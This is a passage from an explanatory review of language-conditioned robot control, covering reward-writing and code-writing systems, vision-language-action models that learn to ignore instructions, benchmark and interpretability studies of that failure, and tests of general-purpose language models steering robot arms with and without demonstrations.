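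Later researchers largely moved away from separate skills. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a shift towards one policy that is shared across many tasks and robot bodies and takes the sentence as an input, instead of matching it to a list of skills.

### Turning the sentence into a score, a program or a map

Another option is to turn the sentence into a test of success and have the robot learn to pass it. Tung and colleagues did this in 2018, using recordings from people who wore head-mounted cameras and microphones and described what they were doing as they moved objects around. For a phrase such as "the coke can is on top of the book", the system found the two objects in the image and scored how well their positions matched the words. During training, the last images of a demonstration had to score higher than the first. A simulated robot could then use this score as its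 reward function and practise until it could produce the arrangement.

Fourteen demonstrations were enough to make the scoring much better than that of the pretrained model it started from. People tend to show related arrangements one after another, such as a can on a book and then the same can beside it, and the system learned from these contrasts to attend to the relation between the objects. But the score depends on where the objects are in a single image, so it can capture "by the sink" but not "gently". A cup the robot slams down ends up in the same place as one it lowers carefully.

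In Language to Rewards, a 2023 system, a large language model writes the reward function itself, as code, and an optimiser then looks for a movement that scores well in a physics simulation. Such a reward can include speed. For example, suppose the model writes a cost for lowering the cup from height h at a constant speed v:

C(v) = a · h/v + b · v²

The first term penalises taking a long time and the second penalises a hard landing. The cost is lowest at v = (ah/2b)^(1/3). With h = 0.2 m, a = 1 and b = 100, the cup comes down at 10 cm per second. The model has to express "gently" as the weight b, and it isn't easy to guess from general knowledge that halving the speed means raising b eightfold, to 800.

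The optimiser can find movements that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs a physics model that handles contact well, and it optimises only for what the formula includes. If the language model leaves out the term that keeps the cup upright, the optimiser may choose a movement that spills the drink.

A language model can also write the robot's program directly, as in the 2022 system Code as Policies. The program might call one routine to find the cup and the sink, calculate a point 10 cm from the sink's edge, and call another routine to lower the cup at 0.05 m per second. Letting the language model choose both numbers is sensible because people have written a great deal about how they handle things, and the person can read the program and change 0.05 to 0.03. But the program can only use the routines that engineers have provided. Without one that reports contact force, it can't wait for the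 counter to take the cup's weight before letting go.

VoxPoser (2023) has a language model write code that fills a three-dimensional grid with values, high where the robot's hand should go and low where it shouldn't. A cubic metre contains a million one-centimetre cells, far more than anyone could describe in words. A motion planner then looks for a path through the high values. This works well for instructions about places, such as "by the sink" or "not over the laptop", and another grid can slow the hand near the counter. But the grids don't predict what happens when the cup touches something, and they leave out any object the camera misses.

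The language models in these early systems are long out of date, and robots that take commands now mostly rely on policies trained on demonstrations. But there is renewed interest in having language models write code for robots, which *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* attributes to newer models that are much better at writing, testing and repairing software. Even with these models, the code still depends on routines for perception and movement.

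### Learning what the words mean from labelled demonstrations

A vision-language-action model has no separate list of skills or written formula, and learns from demonstrations labelled with sentences. For a demonstration with the label ℓ, training adjusts the network so that, given the observation oₜ at each moment t, it gives a high probability to the action aₜ that the demonstrator took. This means making the following sum as small as possible:

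−Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

Here π is the policy. Some developers divide the range of each part of an action into steps, often 256, so the network can predict a step the way it predicts a word. If one command can move the hand up to 5 cm in either direction, each step is about 0.4 mm. Others have the network produce continuous values, often for a short stretch of movement at once.

The demonstrations and their labels determine how a word can affect the robot's movement. Suppose 90 demonstrations of putting down a cup end at 20 cm per second and 10 end at 5 cm per second, and all have the label "put the cup down". If the network predicts the average action, it will lower cups at 18.5 cm per second, a speed that nobody used. If it models the whole range, it will usually produce the faster speed. In either case, it can't learn from these demonstrations that "gently" means 5 cm per second unless someone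 adds the word to the labels of the 10 slow ones. Even then, the sentence may have too little influence on the network's output for the word to make a difference.

Starting from a network trained on web images and text helps most with identifying the objects that words refer to, because the network may recognise a kind of cup that appears in none of the demonstrations. It may also represent "gently" and "softly" as similar. But to turn either word into a speed for a particular arm, it needs training examples of that arm, or a similar one, moving at different speeds.

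Copying also lets errors build up, which labels can't fix. After a small error, the arm is somewhere the demonstrations never went, so the policy's next action is likely to be worse. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes an early remedy called DAgger, in which the robot acts by itself and an expert then marks what it should have done in the situations it reached. Newer world-action models also learn to predict an action's result, which gives them a way to judge whether the action is feasible. In the cup example, such a model might predict that the cup will hit the tap and choose another action.

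### One model for the request, another for the arm

People rarely phrase requests like the labels in a robot's training data. Someone might say, "The baby's asleep, so could you deal with that cup?" Hi Robot, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, handles such requests with two models. A vision-language model uses the camera images to turn the request into a short command, such as "pick up the cup", and a vision-language-action model carries it out. If the person interrupts, the vision-language model can write a different command.

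This resembles SayCan, except that the upper model writes its own commands instead of choosing from a list. This makes it more flexible, but it has no separate estimate of whether each command will succeed. The upper model has to learn from examples what the lower one can do, and it may produce a command that the lower one was never trained to carry out.

Anything the upper model infers also has to reach the lower model through a short command. The upper model may infer from the sleeping baby that the robot should be quiet, and output "lower the cup slowly". If none of the lower model's training labels mentioned speed, "slowly" may have no effect, and the robot will put the cup down with a bang even though the upper model interpreted the request correctly.

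Timing is another difficulty. Hansen and Xu stress that a robot's decisions have to keep up with the physical world. If the upper model takes a second to respond while the hand is moving at 20 cm per second, the hand travels 20 cm before the new command arrives. The upper model can take a second to choose the next step, but the lower model has to react faster than that when the cup begins to slip.

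Later systems divide the work between the two levels differently. In π0.5, also released by Physical Intelligence in 2025, one network first writes the next step in words and then produces the movement to carry it out. This may make it easier to choose steps the robot can perform, though the robot still learns the movements from demonstrations.

In most of these systems, language selects, orders and adjusts movements that the robot learned from demonstrations or engineers built into its controllers. The reward-writing systems go furthest beyond selection because the optimiser can produce a new movement, but they depend on a physics model that someone else supplied. The main exceptions are general-purpose language models that choose an arm's movement targets themselves, without training on robot data.

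### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a recent example of the two-level design. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced it on 10 November as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. The company tested it with the robot maker Apptronik on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, managed the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

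The success rate was 96%, but a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line was running. The robot's reliability also depends on whether a success means placing one bracket or filling a whole container. If it means one bracket and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), compared with 96% of the time if it means a whole container.

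Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), describes how the robot learned its skills. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved performance considerably, and that the robot lost little of this improvement when it moved to the real production line. More generally, Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 with both real demonstrations and simulated practice. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, built the simulations from images of real scenes and produced thousands of variations. A general-purpose model can therefore contribute to a robot's physical skill without controlling its arm, by creating more situations for the robot to practise in.

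智东西 also gives success rates for individual tasks in Google DeepMind's tests:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold a pair of trousers | 0% | 40% |

The length of the request has little to do with these results. The robot fails to fold trousers more often than it succeeds, even though "fold the trousers" is as short and clear as "close the toolbox" and there is no doubt about which object it refers to. Trousers bend differently each time the robot picks them up, so the movement has to change too.

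## Do robots trained on demonstrations follow the words they are given?

A success rate measures how often a robot completes a task, but not whether the robot was following the instruction. Suppose a robot's training data contain only two scenes. Demonstrations with a mug on a table are always labelled "put the mug by the sink", and those with a closed drawer are always labelled "open the drawer". A network that receives an image of the mug can predict the demonstrator's movements without the sentence, so training does not require it to use the sentence. If a user later says "put the mug on the shelf", the robot may still put it by the sink.

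Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with Bayes' rule. With v for the image, ℓ for the sentence and a for the action, the policy is

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The first factor is what demonstrators usually do in such a scene. The fraction is how much likelier the sentence becomes once the action is known. In the two-scene example the image already determines the sentence, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both 1, and the policy collapses to

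π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v)

Lian and colleagues call this the vision shortcut. They also put a limit on what a network can learn from the words:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Once the image is known, the sentence and the action can share no more information than the uncertainty that remains about the sentence. In the example, this uncertainty is zero. It would be one bit if half of the mug demonstrations ended at the shelf, and 0.08 bits if one in a hundred did. In that last case, a network that ignored the sentence would go wrong on only one demonstration in a hundred.

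Real training data often resemble the example, because operators tend to repeat one task many times in a fixed scene. The wording varies little too. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

### Training without the instructions

Lian and colleagues measured how much instructions improve a robot's performance by training the same model with and without them. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the model succeeded 47.8% of the time when trained with instructions and 44.6% when trained without them.

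Their second experiment used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks with a robot arm:

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene comes with one task. In the Goal suite, the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so the robot cannot tell from the image which task the person wants.

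In the third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot recordings and tested in simulated scenes that looked different. A model trained without instructions fitted the training data almost as well as one trained with them (an error of 0.13, compared with 0.08), but it hardly ever succeeded in the new scenes. The researchers conclude that models learn shortcuts even from varied data. But the model trained with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time in those scenes, so it had probably learned something from the words.

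Although these experiments show that a robot can often do without an instruction, a robot trained with instructions may still use them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction from trained policies only at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for the open-source model OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor π0. The instruction therefore mattered for all three, though by very different amounts. Some of the drop may come from the empty instruction being unlike anything in the training data.

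### Asking for mustard when there is only ketchup

A simple way to check whether a robot connects a word with an object is to ask for something that isn't there. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) placed one grocery item in front of a real robot arm and told it to put a different one in the bin. They tried every pairing of ketchup, mustard, coffee and olive oil 20 times with each of three policies from the π0 family. A robot that understood the request would leave the item alone. For most mismatched pairs, the policies picked it up anyway, often in more than 75% of attempts.

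Vo and colleagues trained their policies on 2,000 demonstrations, each with a single item on the table that ended up in the bin. Like the training data for the policies that Jang and colleagues gave empty instructions, these demonstrations included no examples of a robot holding back. The policies succeeded at least 80% of the time when the right item was alone on the table, but their success rate fell below 10% as the researchers added other items.

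### Changing the request but not the scene

A robot that ignores its instructions can still succeed when they are reworded, so rewording is a weak test of whether it follows them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions for ten models, and success fell by an average of 25.3 points, the second smallest drop for any of the seven changes they tried. But when they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", with both on the table, success fell almost to zero, and the robots mostly carried on with the original task.

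New wording can't affect a policy that ignores its instructions, so high scores on reworded instructions are hard to interpret. Recent models do well on this part of LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% for a world-action model, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for another policy. *RoboSeed* also warns that such results do not show that a policy understands all variations in language.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", and the arm moved almost exactly as before. When they kept the original instruction but put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot took the soup. When they left the spot empty, it closed its gripper on air.

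Hou and Zhao looked at which parts of an instruction fail. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and tested π0.5, which had succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks. On the new ones it managed 21.4%:

| What the new instruction changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Which kind of object to move | 29.3% |
| Where to put it | 0% |
| Which of several similar objects, described by position | 11.0% |
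| The action, such as opening a drawer | 31.7% |

The zero comes from 260 attempts. Some were at tasks from the Goal suite, where π0.5 had to use the instruction during training. Apparently it had learned to tell whole instructions apart but not to recombine their parts.

A failure on a new task could also come from a lack of physical skill, so Fang and colleagues recorded what the robot did instead of the requested task. With new instructions in familiar scenes, π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the old training task in 60.9%. When they removed the object used in the old task from one set of scenes, average success across three models doubled from 20% to 40%, so the robots had more of the necessary skill than they had been showing.

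*MESA* (2026), another benchmark, turns this comparison into a language-following rate:

L = S / (S + D)

S is how often the robot completes the requested task, and D is how often it completes another task that the scene allows. Measuring both makes it possible to distinguish choosing the wrong task from dropping the object.

MESA's formula suits a test in *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) that changed only the name of the object to pick up. The newly named object was visible and within reach, and the type of movement and the destination stayed the same. The last column applies the formula to the test's results, with the original object as the only alternative.

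| Setting | Model | Requested object | Original object | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% | 14% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% | 1% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% | 2% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% | 7% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% | 4% |

A robot that ignored the sentence and chose between the two objects at random would score 50%. These policies score far lower because the scene biases them towards the familiar object. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which learn to predict what the camera will see next, but this did not solve the problem.

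### Where the word goes inside the network

One possible explanation is that the name of the requested object gets lost inside the network. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from the activity for the instruction in both π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. This test is easy to pass because that activity comes from the words themselves, but the result rules out a complete loss of the information.

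The researchers then checked whether the information reaches the action. At each layer they computed the action the network would produce if it stopped there, and measured how far this moved when the instruction changed:

D = (1/d) · ‖a_new − a_original‖²

Here d is the number of action values. Random sentences generally changed the predicted action most, the names of other visible objects changed it less, and the names of absent objects changed it least. So the instruction does affect the action, but usually not enough, or not in the right way, to send the arm to a different object.

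Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributes to the action. In π0.5, the instruction accounted for 26–28% of the total on LIBERO, about 2% on a second simulated benchmark and 10% on the real robot. In one example, they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the network's attention from the new words stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked it up.

Training on the robot tasks also changed how π0.5 represents instructions. Before it, representations were similar for instructions that named the same object, but afterwards, in the middle layers, they were similar for instructions for the same scene. One would expect this if the network had learned from the demonstrations that the scene predicts the action. Jiang and colleagues stress that their analysis doesn't establish what causes the failures.

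Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, intervened in the network directly, using a method called activation patching:

1. They ran the network with the correct instruction and saved the activity in every layer.
2. They ran it again on the same image with a corrupted instruction.
3. They repeated the corrupted run with one layer's activity replaced by the saved version, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted action.

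A large change means this layer carries information from the sentence that affects the action. The experiments covered 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations and included synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, names of absent objects and empty instructions. Most of the analysis used a faster approximation because patching every layer is slow.

Reversing "left" and "right" had the largest effect in the early layers of both models. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had hardly more effect than using a synonym, which fits with robots picking up ketchup when asked for mustard. The results for π0.5 are less certain because, on the layers where Wulff and Cangelosi also used exact patching, the approximation matched it poorly (a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T N1.7).

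They compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so their method shows that a word influences the action but can't show that the resulting action is correct. A network can react strongly to "left" and still choose the wrong object. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 mainly on the middle one of three identical cups. When they then asked for the left cup, it touched that cup in only 20% of trials, and when they asked for the right cup, it did so in only 30%.

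### Three ways to make the sentence count

The most direct remedy is to show the network the same image with different instructions and different actions. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this without recording new demonstrations. At points in existing recordings where the robot could have done something else, a vision-language model wrote an alternative instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a simple command, such as "turn right". A small policy trained only on simple commands then generated the matching movement. This raises H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, which was zero in the two-scene example.

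Human judges accepted only about 70% of the alternative instructions, but training on them roughly doubled success in real-world navigation and in picking up objects with distractors nearby. Without distractors, the training made little difference, as one would expect if the robot could already work out the task from the image.

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective and left the data alone. Their network predicts each action twice, once from the image and once from the image and sentence together. Besides copying the demonstration, training rewards a large value of

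log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]

This ratio is high when the sentence makes the demonstrated action more likely than the image alone does. Lian and colleagues estimate it from how well the network can predict the sentence. Success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% in the unfamiliar simulated scenes, and from 59% to 81% on a real robot that picked up vegetables. The gain on the 24 tabletop tasks was smaller, from 47.8% to 52.6%. The method adds no computation when the robot is running, but it is still limited by H(ℓ | v). If every image in the data came with only one instruction, the objective would have nothing to reward. Lian and colleagues call collecting ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution.

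The third remedy works while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the sentence and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_image + ω · (a_sentence − a_image)

Suppose the image-only policy would move the hand 4 cm to the right, towards the familiar object, and adding the sentence reduces this to 1 cm, a shift of 3 cm to the left. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 4.5 cm, so the hand moves 0.5 cm left, towards the requested object. With ω = 3, it would move 5 cm left, which may be too far. Fang and colleagues found that too large an ω makes the robot clumsy.

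With a separately trained image-only policy, this guidance raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of attempts in which π0.5 reached for the right object rose from 30.8% to 46.3%. The time to compute each batch of actions increased from 80 to 133 milliseconds, and memory use almost doubled. The method can only amplify an effect that the words already have. For OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly responded to the words, success rose from 0.4% to 2.1%.

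None of these remedies is close to a full solution. In scenes where several tasks were possible, *RoboFollow* (2026) tested the LangForce objective, a related form of guidance, stronger vision-language models and extra training on questions about images, and found that none made the policies follow instructions reliably.

### Language or data?

Most of the evidence suggests that robots ignore instructions because of the demonstrations and how the network learns from them. The two-scene robot would also ignore numbered buttons in place of the sentence, even though a button isn't vague at all. A network can learn to ignore any signal that the image makes redundant.

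Vo and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used a separate vision-language model to find the objects the instruction mentioned, and hid everything else from the policy. With the same single-item demonstrations as before, the success rate stayed at around 80% even with seven distractors. The instructions were therefore clear enough to identify the right item when something other than the action-trained network interpreted them.

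Small changes to the data also had large effects. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of a main task in each scene and between zero and two of each alternative. These are the combined results for four alternative tasks on a real robot:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

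The extra demonstrations also taught the movements, so not all of this improvement comes from better use of the words. Hou and Zhao found that the approach doesn't easily scale to more tasks. Training π0.5 on one new task raised success on that task from 4% to 90%. Training it on five new tasks and one original task brought success on the new tasks to only 28%, and adding the other original tasks reduced this to 4%. They see this as a basic limitation of current models, though it may partly reflect their modest set-up, which adjusted a small set of added weights on a single graphics card.

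Language adds a difficulty of its own, because people can phrase a request in countless ways and the robot has to learn what each one means. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) describes the language in robot training data as much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary speech. A row of buttons would be easier to cover with demonstrations than language is, but it would let people express far less.

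The gap is especially wide for instructions about how to move. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes these from instructions about what to do, and finds that current models follow the how-to-move instructions poorly, including models designed to follow instructions better. The paper suggests this is because each demonstration usually has one label for its whole length. The arm reaches, slows down, grips and lifts, but the label is "put the cup by the sink" throughout, so the network has little chance to learn which words go with which part of the movement.

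## Can a general-purpose language model move a robot without being shown how?

A policy trained on demonstrations can learn to ignore the instruction, because the image usually predicts the movement well enough. A general-purpose language model learned language from text and pictures instead, and some recent models can directly choose movement targets for a robot arm. This is a good test of the idea that language lacks physical grounding, because the model has to use general knowledge and camera images to fill in whatever the instruction leaves out.

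### From camera images to a position target

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested this on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a robot with two arms. At the start of each attempt, the model receives the instruction and a "task recipe", which describes the task and how the benchmark scores it but gives no sequence of actions. Then a loop begins:

1. The model receives three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the position of each gripper and the angles of the joints.
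2. It replies with a target for one or both grippers: a position in metres, an orientation in degrees and how far to open.
3. Ordinary software with no learned parts works out a path for the joints and moves the arm. If the target is out of reach, the arm stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. The next images arrive with a note of how far the gripper ended up from its target.

The model can repeat this loop up to 100 times. It gets no depth measurements or object positions, so it has to estimate a mug's position in metres from flat images.

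Feedback lets the model correct some of its misjudgements. In one test, the researchers reversed the signs of all the coordinates without telling GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In one scene, after a wrist camera showed the near edge of the table, Astra noted that it had confused forward and back, then picked up the scissors it had been asked for. It succeeded in four of the eight scenes tested this way, and had solved all eight under normal conditions. The reversed limits in the tool's description may have given it a hint.

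### Good at equations, bad at towers

Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. With the same recipes and software, the older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9% in a smaller test. The set-up alone therefore can't explain Astra's result, and the result doesn't hold for language models in general.

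The average hides a lopsided profile. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, the best trained policy:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra completed 40% of attempts at a task that requires the robot to solve an equation, while none of the trained policies ever completed it. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In a task based on mahjong, it could identify the tile that matched the opponent's play but never finished the task. One trained policy finished it 90% of the time.

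Some of Astra's lead may come from the recipes, because nobody reran the trained policies with the same information. Zhang and colleagues also can't rule out that Astra's training data included material about the benchmark. The results come from a simulator. When the researchers tried Astra on real arms, it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, and they stopped the tests. Only one of the 33 attempts they kept was a full success, but the 33 are a selected sample and don't give a reliable success rate.

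### How much of the weakness was the model's?

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, suspected that the software was limiting Astra's performance. The original loop kept only the images from the last two turns and finished each movement before Astra could look again. They let Astra keep every image and stopped each movement after about 0.8 seconds. On a smaller set of RoboDojo trials, these two changes raised Astra's score, which includes partial credit, from 29.7 to 38.0. Its precision score roughly doubled, from 12.7 to 25.0, which is about the same as DM0.5's.

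They then added readings from the gripper's sensors and depth maps that another network estimated from the colour images. With the depth maps, the number of times the gripper closed on nothing in 42 attempts fell from 41 to 16, although the estimated distances were wrong by tens of centimetres. The maps mostly showed correctly which things were nearer, and that seems to have been enough. Finally, they let Astra write code to calculate positions from pixels, with no limit on the number of decisions, and the score reached 50.3.

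None of this involved new wording or training Astra on robot data. A good part of the language model's apparent lack of physical skill was therefore due to a lack of measurements and of chances to look. The remaining problems were mostly specific to particular tasks, such as a plan that didn't suit the arm or a grasp that slipped.

### Real arms and a fast trend

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) compared nine general-purpose models on a real two-armed robot. Each model had 20 trials at each of six tasks, with at most 40 actions per trial. Unlike the hardware tests that Zhang and colleagues had to stop, these trials had a safeguard that limited how far an arm could move in one action.

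The best models reached mean task scores of 45% to 48%. Most of this was partial credit. For example, a model that put two of three objects in a safe but never closed the lid scored 50%. The weaker models wasted many of their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger models. The stronger models were also better at checking their work. In a bowl-stacking task, the bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether or not it held one, so these models tried lifting the bowl to find out.

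From July to October 2026, the best score doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval 36.1 to 59.5 days). This trend can't continue for long on the same scale, because one more doubling would bring the best models close to 100%. The score also partly reflects efficiency, because it measures how much a model gets done in 40 actions. Even so, a limit that a study found in early autumn may already be out of date.

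### Adding a demonstration to the instruction

Direct control is weakest at physical execution, so a demonstration might help. A person can give one in context, by placing a recording in the model's input without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 34 RoboDojo tasks in ten arrangements each. The demonstration always showed the same task in a different arrangement. One version consisted of camera images and the gripper's pose for each image, in the same units as Astra's commands. The other was a written account of the same trajectory.

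| What Astra received | Successes in 340 cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and recipe | 78 | 22.9% |
| The same, plus a demonstration in images and poses | 61 | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a demonstration in text | 44 | 12.9% |

The demonstrations hurt in more cases than they helped. With images and poses, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. If these demonstrations made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that they do harm. With text, 18 cases improved and 52 got worse, a split that chance would match or exceed only about once in 10,000 times.

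Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Astra may already understand the task and lack only the precision to carry it out, which an example doesn't supply. Or it may copy positions and angles that suited the example's arrangement. The first would explain why the demonstrations rarely helped with the 15 tasks Astra never solved alone, where they led to two successes in 150 attempts with images and none with text. Of the two, only the second could explain why success fell on the other tasks. The experiment can't separate either explanation from the effects of the format, the longer input or chance. It ran each case once and used one example per task, so it doesn't show what several demonstrations, or a better-chosen one, would do.

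Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. Astra scored 38.0 without a demonstration, 39.9 with pictures from one, and 35.2 with a text version full of coordinates. In the mahjong task, a demonstration taught Astra a required step without raising its score. Without a demonstration, Astra never passed the tile from one hand to the other, as the task requires. When given one, it copied the handover but then knocked over the row of tiles with the final push and scored zero.

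### When a demonstration does help

Other studies found large gains, and the form of the demonstration seems to matter a lot. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, gave Astra five hard tasks from LIBERO-Plus and varied what it received from an expert's attempt at the same task in a changed scene. Each format had 50 trials:

| What Astra received from the demonstration | Success |
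|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| First and last images | 46% |
| Images from throughout | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Recorded actions and images from throughout | 82% |
| Recorded actions and written steps | 82% |
| All three | 86% |

Images alone didn't help at all, but adding the recorded actions to them did. In one task, Astra kept reaching into a microwave from above, where the door blocked the arm. After receiving recorded actions, it turned the gripper and succeeded, without just replaying the recording. Written steps did better than images, although with 50 trials the 14-point difference could be partly luck. The steps described a procedure, whereas the text that Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used followed one particular trajectory, which may be why text helped in this study and not in the others.

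Demonstrations helped most when the movement itself was difficult. Zhou and colleagues built 36 scenes with simple goals and awkward geometry, such as passing a long bar through a narrow gap. Success rose from 11.1% to 50.0% with demonstrations. On a real robot, one example raised it from 10 of 25 trials to 20 of 25. Astra always put a block in a bowl, with or without an example. Without an example, it never picked up a mango that was too long for the gripper and lay next to a peach, but it succeeded in three of five trials after seeing an example.

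*RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used RoboDojo and still found that one demonstration raised Astra's mean score on ten tasks from 45.6 to 60.6. The whole gain came from building a tower and folding clothes, which improved by 84 and 80 points, while the other eight tasks lost 14 points in total. Astra's score for sorting objects fell from a perfect 100 without the demonstration to 71 with it. Each task had only five trials, so the individual figures are rough, but large gains in handling and a loss in sorting fit what Zhou and colleagues found.

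Liu and colleagues present each demonstration in the same format as the model's record of its own attempt: what the cameras showed, what the robot did, and what the cameras showed next. The demonstration and the record share 24 places. On four tasks, the mean score was 80.25 when the places were split equally and 60.75 when the demonstration took 22 of them. Zhang and colleagues' controller kept very little visual history, and a demonstration may be harder to use when the model can't compare it with what has just happened.

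On a real arm that inserted pegs, folded towels and built a bridge, the mean score rose from 14 with no demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three. But Astra sometimes followed the demonstrations too closely. It perfectly folded the towel used in them, but scored only 40 on a larger one. This supports Zhang and colleagues' second explanation.

A video of a person can help too, although it contains no robot actions. In Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, Astra failed all three attempts to pick up a notebook without a demonstration, but succeeded in two of three after receiving such a video. When unscrewing a bottle cap, it failed all three attempts without a demonstration, succeeded in two of three with a video of a robot, and succeeded in all three when the video came with the recorded actions.

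A model given a recorded demonstration may learn more about the robot than about the task. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) reports that, in a simulated button-pressing task, images with matching action records cut the average completion time by 68.6%. A description of the robot's geometry and cameras, with no demonstration, cut it by 57.4%. An engineer could write that description once, and the user would never have to think about it.

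The model's own attempts can also serve as examples. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026), Astra picked up small objects in eight of nine trials when it had a memory of its earlier actions and their results, and in none of nine without it. With the memory, Opus 5.5 improved from none to four, but Sol 5.6 went from one to none, so not every model can use such a record.

### Systems trained to learn from one example

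Some robot companies train a model to take a demonstration as its input. Skild AI argues that the ability to learn immediately from one or a few examples may be the main reason to pretrain robot models. *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the company's S1 model, announced in August 2026, learns tasks of up to ten minutes from one video of a person. It succeeded in 66% of attempts at new tasks, compared with 9% for an equivalent policy given a sentence instead. Skild AI has not published a paper or released the model, so it is hard to tell how detailed the sentences were. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar system from the same month, Generalist's GEN-1.5, which adapts a skill from a single example, including one performed by a person or taken from a simulation.

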